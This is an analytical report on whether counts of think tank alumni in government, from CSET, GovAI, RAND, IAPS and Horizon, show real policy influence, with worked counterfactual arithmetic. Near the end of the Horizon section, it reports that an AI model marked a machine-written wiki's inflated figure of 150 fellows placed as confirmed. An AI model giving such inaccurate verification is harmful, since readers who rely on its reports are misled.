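# Government placements of think tank alumni as a measure of policy impact

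## What is a government placement, and why do people count them?

A placement is a government post held by someone who works or used to work for a think tank, or who came through a fellowship programme. Organisations that study AI policy often cite their placements as a sign that their work matters, while critics see them as a sign that private donors have too much say in what the government does.

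Jason Matheny's career can support either reading. He ran IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, before he became founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that opened at Georgetown University in January 2019. In 2021 he went to the White House. There he was in charge of technology and national security policy, working for both the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Security Council, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), which accompanied a House hearing. In July 2022 he became president of the research organisation RAND, a job he still held in 2026.

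CSET has good reason to call this a success, and when it announced new funding in 2021, it listed among its achievements that former staff were working at the National Security Council, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and Congress. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) gave a more critical account, describing Matheny's moves as part of a network funded by a single donor. In it, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, described the donor's approach as "planting various people in various places with appropriate funding".

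Both versions skip over something. Matheny had already held a senior government job before CSET existed, so the White House might well have hired him anyway. His departure also looked different to the people who had paid for CSET. In Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, the funder's account of its founding grant, one of the risks was that Matheny might leave, in which case Open Philanthropy would have to reconsider its support. So an event that CSET could count as a placement was also on its funder's list of things that might go wrong. (The funder stayed: the 2021 announcement was of a further $42 million.)

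### The organisations and their funders

Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is the largest funder of AI policy organisations. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has funded all five organisations that come up most often in arguments about placements.

CSET started with $55 million from Open Philanthropy over five years, and by 2021 it said its funding through 2025 totaled more than $100 million. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in the top band, $10 million or more. Google.org and the Musk Foundation are in the band below, and Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia have given smaller sums. Helen Toner, who worked at Open Philanthropy before she helped found CSET, became its interim executive director in 2025, according to its annual report (CSET, 2026).

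GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, began at Yale University in 2016 and now has offices in London and Washington. It does research and runs a full-time fellowship with more than 100 participants a year, according to its 2026 job notice *DC Chief of Staff*. GovAI said in an earlier statement on its finances that most of its funding until then had come from Open Philanthropy.

RAND is much larger, and its main customer is the US government. Federal agencies supplied about 71% of its $469.7 million revenue in fiscal year 2025, according to figures in RAND's *How We're Funded*. Open Philanthropy's gifts are much smaller, but Matheny decides how to spend them. In 2023 they included $5.5 million for research on the risks of advanced AI and $10 million for biosecurity, according to Politico. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* records that Matheny allocated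 a further gift of $6 million to that centre in 2024. (Good Ventures is Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.) The RAND Center on AI, Security, and Technology now continues the centre's work.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a smaller think tank that aims to reduce the risks of advanced AI. IAPS's *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* lists stronger "talent pipelines" alongside research as a way to do this. Open Philanthropy's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy general support* describes a $2.9 million grant for salaries and other running costs. IAPS accepts no money from for-profit organisations.

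The Horizon Institute for Public Service is a fellowship programme, not a think tank. It trains people who know AI or biotechnology and pays them while they work in government offices or at think tanks, including RAND and CSET. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its first class of fellows in 2022. Horizon has since become a separate non-profit with other donors, including the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Its co-founder and director, Remco Zwetsloot, was on the team that launched CSET.

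### Routes into government

People move from these organisations into government by at least six routes, and the terms vary enough that "works in government" can mean quite different things.

| Route | Who pays | Who supervises | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | The government | Senior officials of the administration | Usually until the administration ends, at most |
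| Career hire | The government | Managers in the agency | Open-ended, across administrations |
| IPA assignment | The agency, the home employer or both, as they agree | The host agency | Up to two years, with a possible extension of two more |
| Sponsored fellowship | An outside non-profit | The host office | One or two years at Horizon |
| Secondment | Usually the home employer, sometimes with repayment by the host | The host body | A fixed term, after which the person goes back |
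| Part-time advisory post | The home employer pays the main salary; the government may add a fee | The chair, or the official who wants the advice | A fixed term, or the life of the committee |

Political appointees make up roughly 10% of White House staff, according to *The US AI policy landscape*, a guide from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours. The rest are career civil servants, and the administration expects both groups to advance its policies whether or not they agree with them. Congressional staff are neither political appointees nor career civil servants. A member or committee hires them directly, pays them from its own budget and can dismiss them fairly freely.

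The Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) lets universities, non-profits and some other bodies lend people to federal agencies. A person on an IPA assignment remains an employee of the home organisation. CSET, which describes itself as a "launchpad for future decision-makers", calls its version Public Service Fellowships. Staff near the end of their time at the think tank can be considered for a year in an agency. A secondment, the usual British term for a loan of staff, works in much the same way, on terms the two employers set in writing.

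The outside organization pays a sponsored fellow's salary. Horizon fellows first get about ten weeks of part-time training in how policy gets made. Fellows and host offices then interview each other, and if both sides agree, Horizon funds the post. In 2023 most fellows had a base salary of $105,000, and recent graduates got $70,000. Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that he kept pay down to avoid attracting people who would later refuse a government salary. The host office directs the fellow's work. Senator Martin Heinrich's office, for example, told Politico that its Horizon fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff.

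Advisory posts are the easiest to overlook because the holder never leaves the think tank. While Matheny was setting up CSET, for example, he also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018.

The routes also overlap. The Senate Commerce Committee took on a Horizon fellow and later hired that person full-time. A fellow can spend a first year at a think tank and a second in Congress, and then both Horizon and the think tank can list the fellow as their own.

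### What a placement claim assumes

Anyone who offers a placement as evidence of influence, with pride or with alarm, is assuming a chain of five links:

1. The organisation trained the person, or selected someone able.
2. The person got a government post.
3. The post carries discretion, meaning room to decide something or to sway those who do.
4. The person uses that discretion differently from the way another holder of the post would have.
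5. Policy changes as a result.

Someone who counts alumni in government observes only the second link, that people got posts. The other four need evidence of their own.

GovAI gets nearly 20,000 applications a year for a little over 100 fellowship places, so it accepts roughly one applicant in 200. People selected at that rate would probably have done well without the fellowship. Identifying them may still be useful to a government that's short of expertise, but it isn't the same as developing their abilities.

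Discretion varies widely between posts. 80,000 Hours separates formal powers, such as the Bureau of Industry and Security's control over exports of advanced chips, from informal ones, such as White House offices' ability to steer agencies they cannot legally command. It also warns that an intern in Congress will probably spend much of the day answering phones. A simple tally counts that intern and the head of technology policy at the National Security Council equally.

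The fourth link is the hardest to check because it requires a comparison with somebody who didn't get the job. Matheny may have made choices at the White House that another appointee would not have made, but neither his job title nor his background at CSET shows whether he did. Assurances from host offices don't help much either. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator "is the decider of the policy", but a Senate office would say that whether or not a fellow had changed the senator's mind.

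### Talent pipeline or influence

Much of the disagreement over placements comes from confusing a talent pipeline with influence. A talent pipeline recruits, trains and introduces people who then take government jobs, whatever their views. An organisation has influence if the government makes different decisions than it would have made without the organisation or its alumni. A pipeline can work well without any influence. For example, when asked for highlights of Horizon's first year, Zwetsloot picked a fellow who helped run the Department of Health and Human Services' programme of free home COVID tests and masks, in a new office that might otherwise have struggled to find staff. That work counts as useful even if the fellow didn't change the policy.

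Horizon claims only to bring people into government. Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and doesn't screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon turns down donors who want to use the fellowship to bring about specific policies. But Politico found an Open Philanthropy document, last updated in August 2022, that said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said that the programme valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview. That falls well short of a test of belief, but it suggests that in the programme's first year the funder cared about more than technical skill.

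CSET lists three founding ambitions: to answer important questions about emerging technology with evidence, to produce work that influences policy outcomes, and to prepare its own team for policymaking careers. Placement is therefore a goal for CSET as well as an indicator of impact. If an analyst leaves for the Pentagon, CSET has done part of what it set out to do, even if nothing at the Pentagon changes. But the placement doesn't automatically count towards the separate ambition of influencing policy.

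When Open Philanthropy made CSET's founding grant, it listed training people for "key roles within the policy community" among the center's goals. It also argued that a policymaking apparatus that took the accident risks of AI seriously could be especially important in reducing them. Counting placements can't show whether officials came to take those risks seriously or acted on them.

### Who counts, and what they want to show

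The organisations count placements to persuade funders and recruits. CSET listed its former staff in government in a 2021 funding announcement, next to a list of official reports that had cited its research. GovAI mentions "senior policymakers" among its alumni in a job advertisement, presumably to show applicants that working there can help their careers. In the same sentence, it also mentions alumni outside government who are senior staff at AI companies or founders of new organisations.

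Donors and their advisers want to know whether a grant produced anything, and careers are easier to see than changes in policy. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, relies on the programme's perfect placement rate but concedes that it is too early to judge confidently the fellowship's effect on careers. The concession matters more than the rate, because a placement rate cannot show which fellows would have gone into government anyway.

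Journalists who count placements are usually trying to show the reach of a single donor. The Washington Examiner headline *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* jumps from placement, the second link of the chain, to influence, the fifth, without mentioning the links between. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with given resources; many of its members worry about catastrophic risks from AI.) Journalists also define placements loosely. Politico's opening tally of "more than a dozen AI fellows" included people at think tanks, who held no government post.

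Watchdogs care less about the number of placements than about what the people placed work on. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, which monitors the federal government, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which the organisation funding them has a policy interest. By that standard, even one fellow drafting a bill on such an issue would be a problem. Stretton saw a conflict of interest in Horizon's case because of Open Philanthropy's ties to the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy denied that money motivated the funder or its grantees.

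## What have the AI policy organisations reported about their alumni?

AI policy organisations have published little about where their alumni go, and most of it covers a broader category than government posts. RAND and IAPS describe where their former fellows have gone without giving figures. CSET, GovAI and Horizon have published figures, but these don't all measure the same thing.

| Organisation | Figure | Date | Out of how many | Government posts only? |
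|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | 19 former staff and students in public service | End of 2021 | 95 staff and 78 students ever employed | Probably, though CSET doesn't define "public service" |
| GovAI | About 60% of fellowship alumni in a longer-term AI governance role after a year | Early 2026 | No total | No, companies and think tanks count too |
| Horizon | More than 80 fellows placed since 2022, a "100% placement rate" | 2026 | Apparently all fellows | No, think tanks count too |
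| Horizon | "More than 90%" of alumni moved to full-time roles | No date | "Dozens" | Unclear |
| Horizon | Over 150 people moved into technology policy | End of 2025 | No total | No |

### CSET

CSET's figure is the most complete. In a report on its first three years, CSET wrote that 19 former staff and students had moved into public service roles. That was 11% of the 95 staff and 78 students it had employed by then.

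That total of 173 includes people who still worked at CSET, though. CSET had 53 full-time staff at the time, so at most 120 people had left, and the 19 were at least 16% of them.

CSET also doesn't say how many of the 19 were analysts and how many were students who had worked there for a semester or two. At most 42 staff had left. If Matheny was the only one of them to enter public service and the other 18 people were students, the rate for departing staff was about 2%. If 18 were staff and one was a student, it was about 43%. That range is too wide to show whether CSET's analysts tend to go into government.

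CSET didn't name the 19 or list the agencies they went to. It did profile four people in the same report, and their careers show how much depends on the counting rule:

- Cindy Martinez worked at CSET while she was a master's student, then became a policy analyst at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.
- Saif Khan, a semiconductor specialist, was on loan to the National Security Council.
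- Tina Huang had worked in a congressional office through a CSET fellowship, then took a job at a Stanford institute.
- Darrin Gladman had become a data scientist at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton.

If a placement has to be a government job held by someone who has left CSET, only Martinez counts. If staff on loan count as well, so does Khan. If any spell in a government office is enough, Huang makes three out of four. (CSET presumably chose these four because they had good stories to tell, so they're no guide to the overall rate.)

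Martinez had advised senior officials at the Department of Homeland Security before she came to CSET, and she said she applied because she wanted to understand emerging technology better for her future work. CSET may well have made her a better analyst, but she already had government experience, and a count of alumni in public service doesn't distinguish her from someone who had never considered government work before joining.

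People also move from government to think tanks, which alumni counts don't record. Melissa Flagg was a deputy assistant secretary of defense before she became a senior fellow at CSET, where she said she had access to more data than she'd had in the Pentagon. Alan Estevez, a former under secretary of commerce, joined CSET's new advisory board in October 2025. Former officials like these, rather than alumni, could account for some of CSET's access to agencies.

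CSET hasn't updated the figure of 19 in its later annual reviews. In its letter about 2022, it reported that four researchers had started one-year fellowships at agencies such as State, Defense and Commerce. Those four should not be added to the 19, because people on such fellowships normally remain CSET employees. For the following year, CSET (2023) counted 63 full-time staff, more than 600 engagements with decision-makers and eight testimonies, but not its alumni in government. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) and *Annual Report 2025* (2026) also concentrate on briefings, testimony and research.

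CSET left the running total out of its letter on 2022, months before Politico's article appeared in October 2023, so bad press is unlikely to have caused the change. CSET may have dropped the total because most of its staff do research, and briefings and testimony are closer to what they produce than alumni placements are.

The old rate is now of little use, because more people have since left CSET and nobody outside it can say how many of them went into government. CSET hired 21 staff in 2022 and gained 41 "new colleagues" in 2023, some of whom may have been interns. With 63 full-time staff remaining, the number of former staff must have grown from about 42 at the end of 2021 to between 53 and 94 two years later.

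CSET still publishes some names. In July 2026, *Empowering Tomorrow's Leaders*, its page on public service fellowships, listed one researcher then serving in government, Josh Goldstein, who was at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CSET's *Our Team* still listed him as a research fellow that month. Someone on an IPA assignment can hold both roles, but Goldstein therefore has a government placement without being an alumnus, and a count of "former staff", like the one from 2021, would miss him.

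CSET's profile page *Emily S. Weinstein* lists her under "Alumni" but describes her as "currently" a senior adviser at the Commerce Department on an Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment. If CSET lent her to the department, she was still a CSET employee when she started there. The page is undated, so she may have left the job some time ago.

### GovAI

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimated that about 60% of its alumni had settled into a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship, but didn't give the number of people this percentage was based on. Most of the others were in graduate school, temporary roles or other fields, including AI safety work outside governance.

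"AI governance" includes many jobs outside government. GovAI names seven employers of its 2025 fellows, and only one, the UK AI Security Institute, is a government body. Three are think tanks or similar non-profits, and the other three are Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, which AI companies set up to work together on safety. In the introduction, the director also mentions the US Senate as a destination. The 60% therefore counts a fellow who writes safety policy at an AI company the same as one who regulates AI companies in government.

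The share in government is probably well below 60%, but GovAI's categories don't show how far below. Even 60% isn't quite an upper limit, because GovAI could easily have counted some people working in government under "temporary roles", such as a sponsored fellow spending a year in a Senate office or someone on a short government contract.

The estimate also can't cover the 2025 fellows, who are the subject of most of the report. GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, and the first 2025 cohort began its three-month fellowship in January 2025, so nobody from that year had been out of the programme for a year. The 60% must come from earlier, smaller classes. GovAI says its 81 fellows in 2025 were a 125% increase on the year before, which implies 36 fellows in 2024. If the estimate covers only that class, the 60% is about 22 people. GovAI doesn't say which classes it included or how many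 former fellows it traced.

The programme has also changed since then, so a later figure of 60% might reflect quite a different mix of careers. GovAI added a Washington fellowship in October 2025 and planned a track for summer 2026 for people who work in communications, operations, fundraising and other jobs outside research.

GovAI gives two totals for its 2025 fellows. The director, Ben Garfinkel, refers to 74 participants in his introduction, while the chapter on talent gives 81. GovAI doesn't explain the difference, but 81 fits better with the rest of the report. GovAI expected around 100 fellows in 2026 and called that an increase of nearly 25%. The increase would be 23% from 81 and 35% from 74. Perhaps seven people dropped out, or Garfinkel used an older count. The discrepancy is small, but it concerns people who were on GovAI's own programme that year, and finding out where they all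 work a year later is much harder than counting them.

GovAI gives less detail about the staff it lends to governments. It reports that the number of staff on full-time or part-time secondment rose over the past year, with some going to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and others to the OECD. It gives a number only for the OECD, where two people supported the Strategic Foresight Unit. Whether those two held government posts is debatable, because the OECD is an intergovernmental organisation that advises its member countries.

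A tally of alumni in government can also miss secondments that have ended. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, was once seconded to the UK Cabinet Office as a senior AI policy specialist. He isn't an alumnus and no longer holds the post, but his experience of government may be as useful to GovAI as having a former colleague in Whitehall.

GovAI has better data in what it calls its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, which it plans to use to improve its outreach, selection and career support. A one-page summary of this data by type of employer and year of fellowship would clear up most of the problems with the 60% figure.

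Even a good database would need a rule about who counts as an alumnus. GovAI planned to run its part-time online policy course in autumn 2026 for congressional and executive branch staff, along with think tank researchers. The staffers would already have government jobs when they enrolled, so counting them as alumni would raise GovAI's number of alumni in government without GovAI having moved anyone there.

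### RAND and IAPS

RAND has said that alumni of its technology centre went on to the National Security Council, the Commerce Department, Congress and the UK AI Security Institute. This would be true even if only one person had gone to each, and it doesn't show when they left RAND or how many of their colleagues went elsewhere. The list also names the destinations most likely to impress readers, as one would expect on a page meant to attract applicants or donors.

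Alumni of RAND's technology centre are a more sensible group to count than alumni of RAND as a whole. Most RAND researchers don't work on AI, and a large organisation funded mainly by federal contracts will always have former staff in federal agencies. Interpreting a count of the centre's alumni also requires knowing how many there are in total and whether they include people who were at RAND before the centre opened.

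IAPS also describes its former fellows' destinations in general terms. However, its classes are small enough that an outsider can look up each fellow. This is slow, but it gives a placement rate that doesn't depend on how IAPS describes its results.

### Horizon

The Horizon Institute for Public Service publishes more figures than the other organisations, mostly in notices meant to attract applicants. In a job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate*, Horizon said it had placed more than 80 fellows in full-time posts since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026, its largest class so far. It also claimed a "100% placement rate" and said that a large majority of alumni stay in policy and public service careers.

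These placements aren't all in government. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a careers office repost of the 2026 call for applications, says fellows apply to one of three tracks, which are the executive branch, Congress and think tanks. Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. Horizon has also added a senior level for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience, some of whom will advise senior decision-makers. A recent graduate at a think tank and a veteran advising an agency head each count as one fellow placed. Horizon's notices don't show how many of the 80 are in government and how many are at think tanks.

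The 100% rate is less remarkable given how the programme works. Horizon decides how many fellows to take, introduces them to possible hosts and then pays their salaries. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, an entry in a grants directory, lists the salary as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows. At the standard rate, salaries for a class of 35 would come to almost $4 million a year.

The design of Horizon's programme nearly guarantees a 100% placement rate. The rate would fall only if Horizon chose an applicant, trained them, offered them to offices across Washington at no charge, and still found no taker. Fellows on one track might also be able to fall back on another. The rate is useful to applicants, who can expect a post after training, but it isn't comparable to the placement rate of, say, a law school, where employers show that they value the graduates by paying them.

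Horizon also doesn't say in these notices whether someone who withdraws during training still counts as a fellow. If they don't, the placement rate would be 100% almost by definition, because everyone without a host would have dropped out of the calculation.

Jobs after the fellowship are better evidence that employers want these people, since someone else then has to pay them. In another call for applicants, Horizon Institute for Public Service said that "more than 90%" of its "dozens" of alumni had moved to full-time roles. But "dozens" could mean 30 people or 70. Neither this figure nor the claim that a large majority stay in "policy and public service careers" distinguishes a fellow hired by a Senate committee from one who went to a think tank with the same funder as Horizon.

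Horizon has no comparison group either, so its 90% retention rate could mean that it helped these people into their careers, or that it was good at picking people who would have had those careers anyway.

The placement rate that Founders Pledge relied on in its recommendation to donors supports the modest claim that Horizon can run its programme and find willing hosts. A donor who wants more technical experts in government needs to know how many fellows took government posts and how many were still in government a year after Horizon stopped paying them.

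Horizon also runs shorter programmes, and its claims about these are looser. An invitation to its August 2026 workshop in Washington, reposted as La Follette School of Public Affairs' *Apply by 6/21 to attend Horizon's AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* (2026), lists places that the previous year's attendees were "working at or affiliated with", including the White House's science office, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a House committee and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. "Affiliated with" could cover an unpaid fellowship or an internship. Attending a workshop is also a much weaker tie than spending a year or two on Horizon's payroll, and some attendees may already have had a job lined up.

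In a rare statement about the counterfactual, one participant quoted in the same invitation doubted that they would have moved into policy without the workshop. Nearly 90% of attendees also said they were more excited about a policy career afterwards. However, Horizon chose the testimonial, and excitement at the end of a workshop doesn't show that attendees went on to policy jobs. Asking people what they would otherwise have done is still a sensible start, and a survey of every former fellow that included this question would be more useful than the 100% figure.

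Figures for different programmes are easy to confuse. In its review of 2025, Horizon wrote that in three years its programmes had helped more than 150 people move into "emerging technology policy". That figure covers more than one programme, and "emerging technology policy" can include work outside government. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, recorded it as "Fellows Placed: 150", and an AI model checked the entry against the quotation and marked it as confirmed. Horizon's own figure for fellows placed was a little over 80, so the wiki's number is nearly twice as high.

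### Who is in government in late 2026?

The organisations' pages don't reliably show who works in government now. Matheny, the best-known of the alumni, left the White House for RAND in 2022. CSET's *Jason Matheny* has the same "Alumni" tag as Weinstein's page, so the tag alone doesn't distinguish people in government from people who have left it. Weinstein's page has no date, so it is uncertain whether she works in government now.

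Martinez's job title is out of date in another way, because the Pentagon folded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center into a new office in 2022. She may have moved there with the rest of the staff. Goldstein was at his agency in July 2026, on a fellowship that normally lasts a year. Jade Leung, who used to work at GovAI, was the British prime minister's AI adviser and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute when she spoke at a GovAI event in November 2025.

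The most recent dated evidence of a government post is for Goldstein and Leung, and it is five months old in one case and more than a year old in the other. Lists of alumni in government go out of date as fellowships end, administrations change and people find better jobs. None of these organisations has published a dated list that it keeps current.

### What an outsider can calculate

Of the figures for CSET, GovAI and Horizon, only CSET's comes close to a rate of entry into government. CSET's figures imply that 11% of the people who had passed through it by the end of 2021 had gone into public service, or roughly 16% if current staff are excluded. The 16% is a minimum, because some of the students and part-time staff would still have been working there. An estimated 22 members of GovAI's 2024 class went on to longer-term work in AI governance, if that was the class GovAI measured. Horizon's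 total should pass 115 fellows once the 2026 class has started work.

Adding these numbers together would be a mistake, because two organisations can count the same person. For example, GovAI and Horizon could both count a former GovAI fellow who joined Horizon and then went to work in a Senate office. Without names, nobody can remove the duplicates.

The figures also cover different periods. GovAI looked at where people were a year after their fellowship. CSET and Horizon reported running totals of people who had ever made a move, which can't go down. If Matheny was one of CSET's 19, he would still be in that total today, more than four years after he left the government.

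## Do the counts show that an organisation put people into government?

IAPS's first fellowship lasted three months and ended in October 2024. Afterwards, IAPS described the background, project and next step of all twelve fellows, including those who did not go into government. The number in government is three, two or none, depending on the counting rule.

### Twelve fellows, counted three ways

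Three of the twelve fellows were working for a public body when IAPS wrote up the results. Christopher Covino advised the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Sumaya Nur Adan advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology on AI risk, and Ulysse Richard was a consultant to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. If any public body counts as government, a quarter of the class was in government. If only national governments count, the number falls to two, because the UN isn't one. If only posts that the fellow clearly got after the fellowship count, the number is zero.

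| Fellow | Public body | When the work began | What came later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covino | CISA, as a contractor | By the time of the fellowship | Joined IAPS's staff |
| Adan | UK science and technology department | Unknown | Left the department |
| Richard | UN disarmament office, as a consultant | By the time of the fellowship | Still a UN consultant in a later profile |

Covino worked for The Rosslyn Group, a company that had CISA as a client, according to The Cipher Brief's *Christopher Covino*, so he wasn't a government employee. He already had that job while he was a fellow, since a contributor note from the think tank CEPA, also titled *Christopher Covino*, lists both positions together. If contractors don't count, only Adan is left in a national government.

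IAPS's profile *Ulysse Richard*, written while he was a fellow, already includes his UN work, and IAPS later said he would continue it.

Adan's case is uncertain because IAPS's *Sumaya Nur Adan* lists her work with the African Commission and a UN office but no job at the department. She may have started there during the fellowship or after it, or she may already have had the job and left it out. IAPS gave her next step as a research affiliation at Oxford and more work with IAPS, which suggests that it saw the department as part of her background. If she started after the fellowship, the strict count rises from none to one, or 8% of the class.

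This doesn't reflect badly on IAPS, because it didn't present the three as placements. But an organisation that wanted a good number could truthfully have written "a quarter of our fellows work in government or international bodies", and readers would have pictured people leaving the fellowship for government. Covino moved in the opposite direction. He stopped advising CISA and became a senior researcher at IAPS, according to IAPS's *Christopher Covino*.

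The other nine mostly went to non-profits. Three joined The Future Society, which works on AI governance in Europe and elsewhere, and others went to GovAI, a RAND fellowship, Microsoft and the AI Futures Project. Jamie Bernardi planned to look for a role in UK AI policy, which could have meant government, but the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, later described him as an independent researcher. On this evidence, the 2024 fellowship supplied people to AI policy organisations much more than to government.

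### Several organisations can claim the same person

At least four of the twelve also had ties to GovAI or RAND. Bernardi had been a GovAI winter fellow earlier in 2024, according to IAPS's *Jamie Bernardi*. Adan had been a GovAI summer fellow, according to Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Sumaya Nur Adan*, which also says she has left the department. Vinay Hiremath went from IAPS to GovAI, where he is a research scholar, according to GovAI's *Vinay Hiremath*. Christian Chung went on to RAND's fellowship in technology and security policy.

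If Adan's job at the department counts as a placement, both IAPS and GovAI can include it in their totals. If Chung takes a government job after RAND, both RAND and IAPS can count him, and Princeton, where he is doing a PhD, has at least as strong a claim as either.

The overlap isn't peculiar to IAPS. ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a page from a research fellowship programme in Cambridge, names 27 of its more than 200 former fellows. Seven of the 27 are at GovAI, RAND or IAPS, and any of them who later moves into government will be an alumnus of two organisations. (One of the seven, Claire Dennis, appears in the list under GovAI, although a profile higher up the same page says she now works at Microsoft.)

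ERA's page also shows how much the choice of names can affect the apparent placement rate. Four of the 27 alumni named are at the British or American government's AI institute. That's 15% of those named but only about 2% of everyone who has been through ERA. The true rate must be at least 2%, since ERA says it is showing only some of its alumni, but we can't tell from the page how much higher it is.

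Two organisations can honestly count the same person, since both may have helped. Giving each half the credit doesn't settle how much each contributed. Suppose someone did two fellowships and then got a government job. If they needed both, missing either one would have meant not getting the job. If either would have been enough, they would still have got it without the other. The right amount of credit depends on what would otherwise have happened, which a list of alumni doesn't show.

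### What would the person have done otherwise?

For the people who went through a programme, a simple formula gives the number who entered government because of it:

additional entrants = n × (p1 − p0)

Here n is the number of people in the programme, p1 is their chance of entering government after doing it, and p0 is the chance they would have had without it.

Suppose a programme has 80 fellows and 20% of them enter government. It can truthfully report 16 placements. But if 15% of the fellows would have entered government anyway, 12 of those placements would have happened without the programme, so it added only 4.

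The organisation can measure p1 by finding out where its alumni work. Nobody can observe p0, and the estimated effect depends heavily on it. If p0 were 10%, the 16 placements would include eight additional entrants. If it were 20%, there would be none. If it were 25%, the programme would have reduced the number of people entering government by four. This last case is plausible, because a fellowship that introduces people to think tanks and AI companies could easily draw away some who would otherwise have joined the civil service.

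p0 has to describe these particular people. An average, such as the share of all policy graduates who go into government, is a poor estimate of it if the programme chooses its fellows carefully, because those fellows will differ from the average.

The formula also treats entry as all or nothing, when a programme might just bring it forward. A fellow who joins a department in 2026 instead of 2028 gives the government two extra years of work. That person would look like an additional entrant in a 2027 count but not in a 2029 one.

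Sponsored fellowships do better on this test, at least while the funding lasts. For Horizon fellows on a government track, p1 is close to 100%, and many of them presumably wouldn't have found a place in a Senate office that year without the fellowship.

### Who would have had the post otherwise?

Even if a fellow would never have entered government without the programme, the placement may change the government little, because somebody else would have held the post. The placement's effect on the government is the difference between the fellow and that other person, which might be in skill, views or both.

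In an ordinary career job, the person who would otherwise have been hired is the runner-up. If an AI institute has five strong candidates for a post and a former GovAI fellow narrowly beats the next one, the institute would have been nearly as well off without GovAI. The difference could be large if the fellow was the only applicant who understood how to test an AI model. For a political appointment, the same administration would have picked the replacement and would have wanted someone who shared its aims, so the range of alternatives is fairly narrow.

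Often, nobody else would have filled a sponsored fellow's post, because it exists only while the sponsor pays for it. Without the fellow, an aide with four other subjects would cover AI, or nobody would. Placements in sponsored posts are therefore the most likely to change something, which should matter to both sponsors and critics.

The two counterfactuals can give very different answers about the same person. Suppose the four additional entrants in the invented example all took existing jobs that their departments would have filled anyway. The programme has changed four careers and who holds four government jobs, but not the number of officials. The people who lost out may have taken other government jobs, displacing other candidates in turn. If a former IAPS fellow gets a job ahead of a former RAND fellow, IAPS can report one more placement, but the number of officials from this group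 of organisations stays the same.

An organisation that claims to help people start careers in government needs to show only what those people would have done without its help. To show that it changed who makes policy, it also needs to show who would otherwise have filled their posts. Whether better staff are a benefit in themselves is a separate question.

### How much of it is selection?

IAPS is about as selective as GovAI. It chose 29 fellows from over 5,600 applicants in 2025, or about one in 193, according to IAPS (2025), while GovAI received 18,000 applications for its 81 places. Both organisations had a very large pool of applicants to choose from, although these figures exaggerate how hard it is for a serious candidate to get in, since many applicants to any programme are unsuitable. GovAI's figure also counts applications rather than people, so anyone who applied to two of its three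 cohorts could be counted twice.

With that many applicants to choose from, a programme could have an excellent placement rate and no effect. Suppose that only 2% of IAPS's 5,600 applicants, an invented figure, would enter government with or without the fellowship. That would be 112 people, almost four times the number of places. If the selection panel could recognise them, it could fill the whole class from this group, and every fellow would enter government without the fellowship having added anyone.

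A policy fellowship's selection panel will tend to favour applicants who were already likely to enter government, even if it doesn't mean to, because people who know how a ministry works, have contacts in it and have thought about how to get a job there will usually write better applications. No panel could pick out such people perfectly, and IAPS isn't trying to.

Selectivity doesn't always raise p0, though. A programme might choose a brilliant engineer from a technology company who would otherwise have had almost no chance of going into government. Rida Fayyaz, for example, came to the 2024 IAPS class from project management at companies including Tesla and Apple. She went to Microsoft afterwards, so she isn't a placement. If someone like her did go into government, the fellowship would be much more likely to have caused it than it would be for a graduate of a public policy school. So acceptance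 rates don't give the size of the selection effect on government careers.

Some fellows have already worked in government. IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists 28 people, at least nine of whom have served in a national government or its armed forces. Seven of the nine are among the ten senior fellows. Yvette Bourcicot was a principal deputy assistant secretary of the US Army. Calvin Duff had spent ten years in the British Foreign Office. He had also just finished a GovAI fellowship, so two organisations could claim him too.

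At least two of the nine still seemed to be serving when IAPS introduced the class: Ben Carroll at the UK AI Security Institute and Fabio Garcia, a pilot in the US Marine Corps. If all nine are in government in 2027, IAPS could say that 32% of its 2026 fellows work there, even if no one has entered government for the first time. Teaching officials about AI is a different achievement from bringing in someone new, though it may well be a good use of a fellowship, perhaps a better one than training newcomers.

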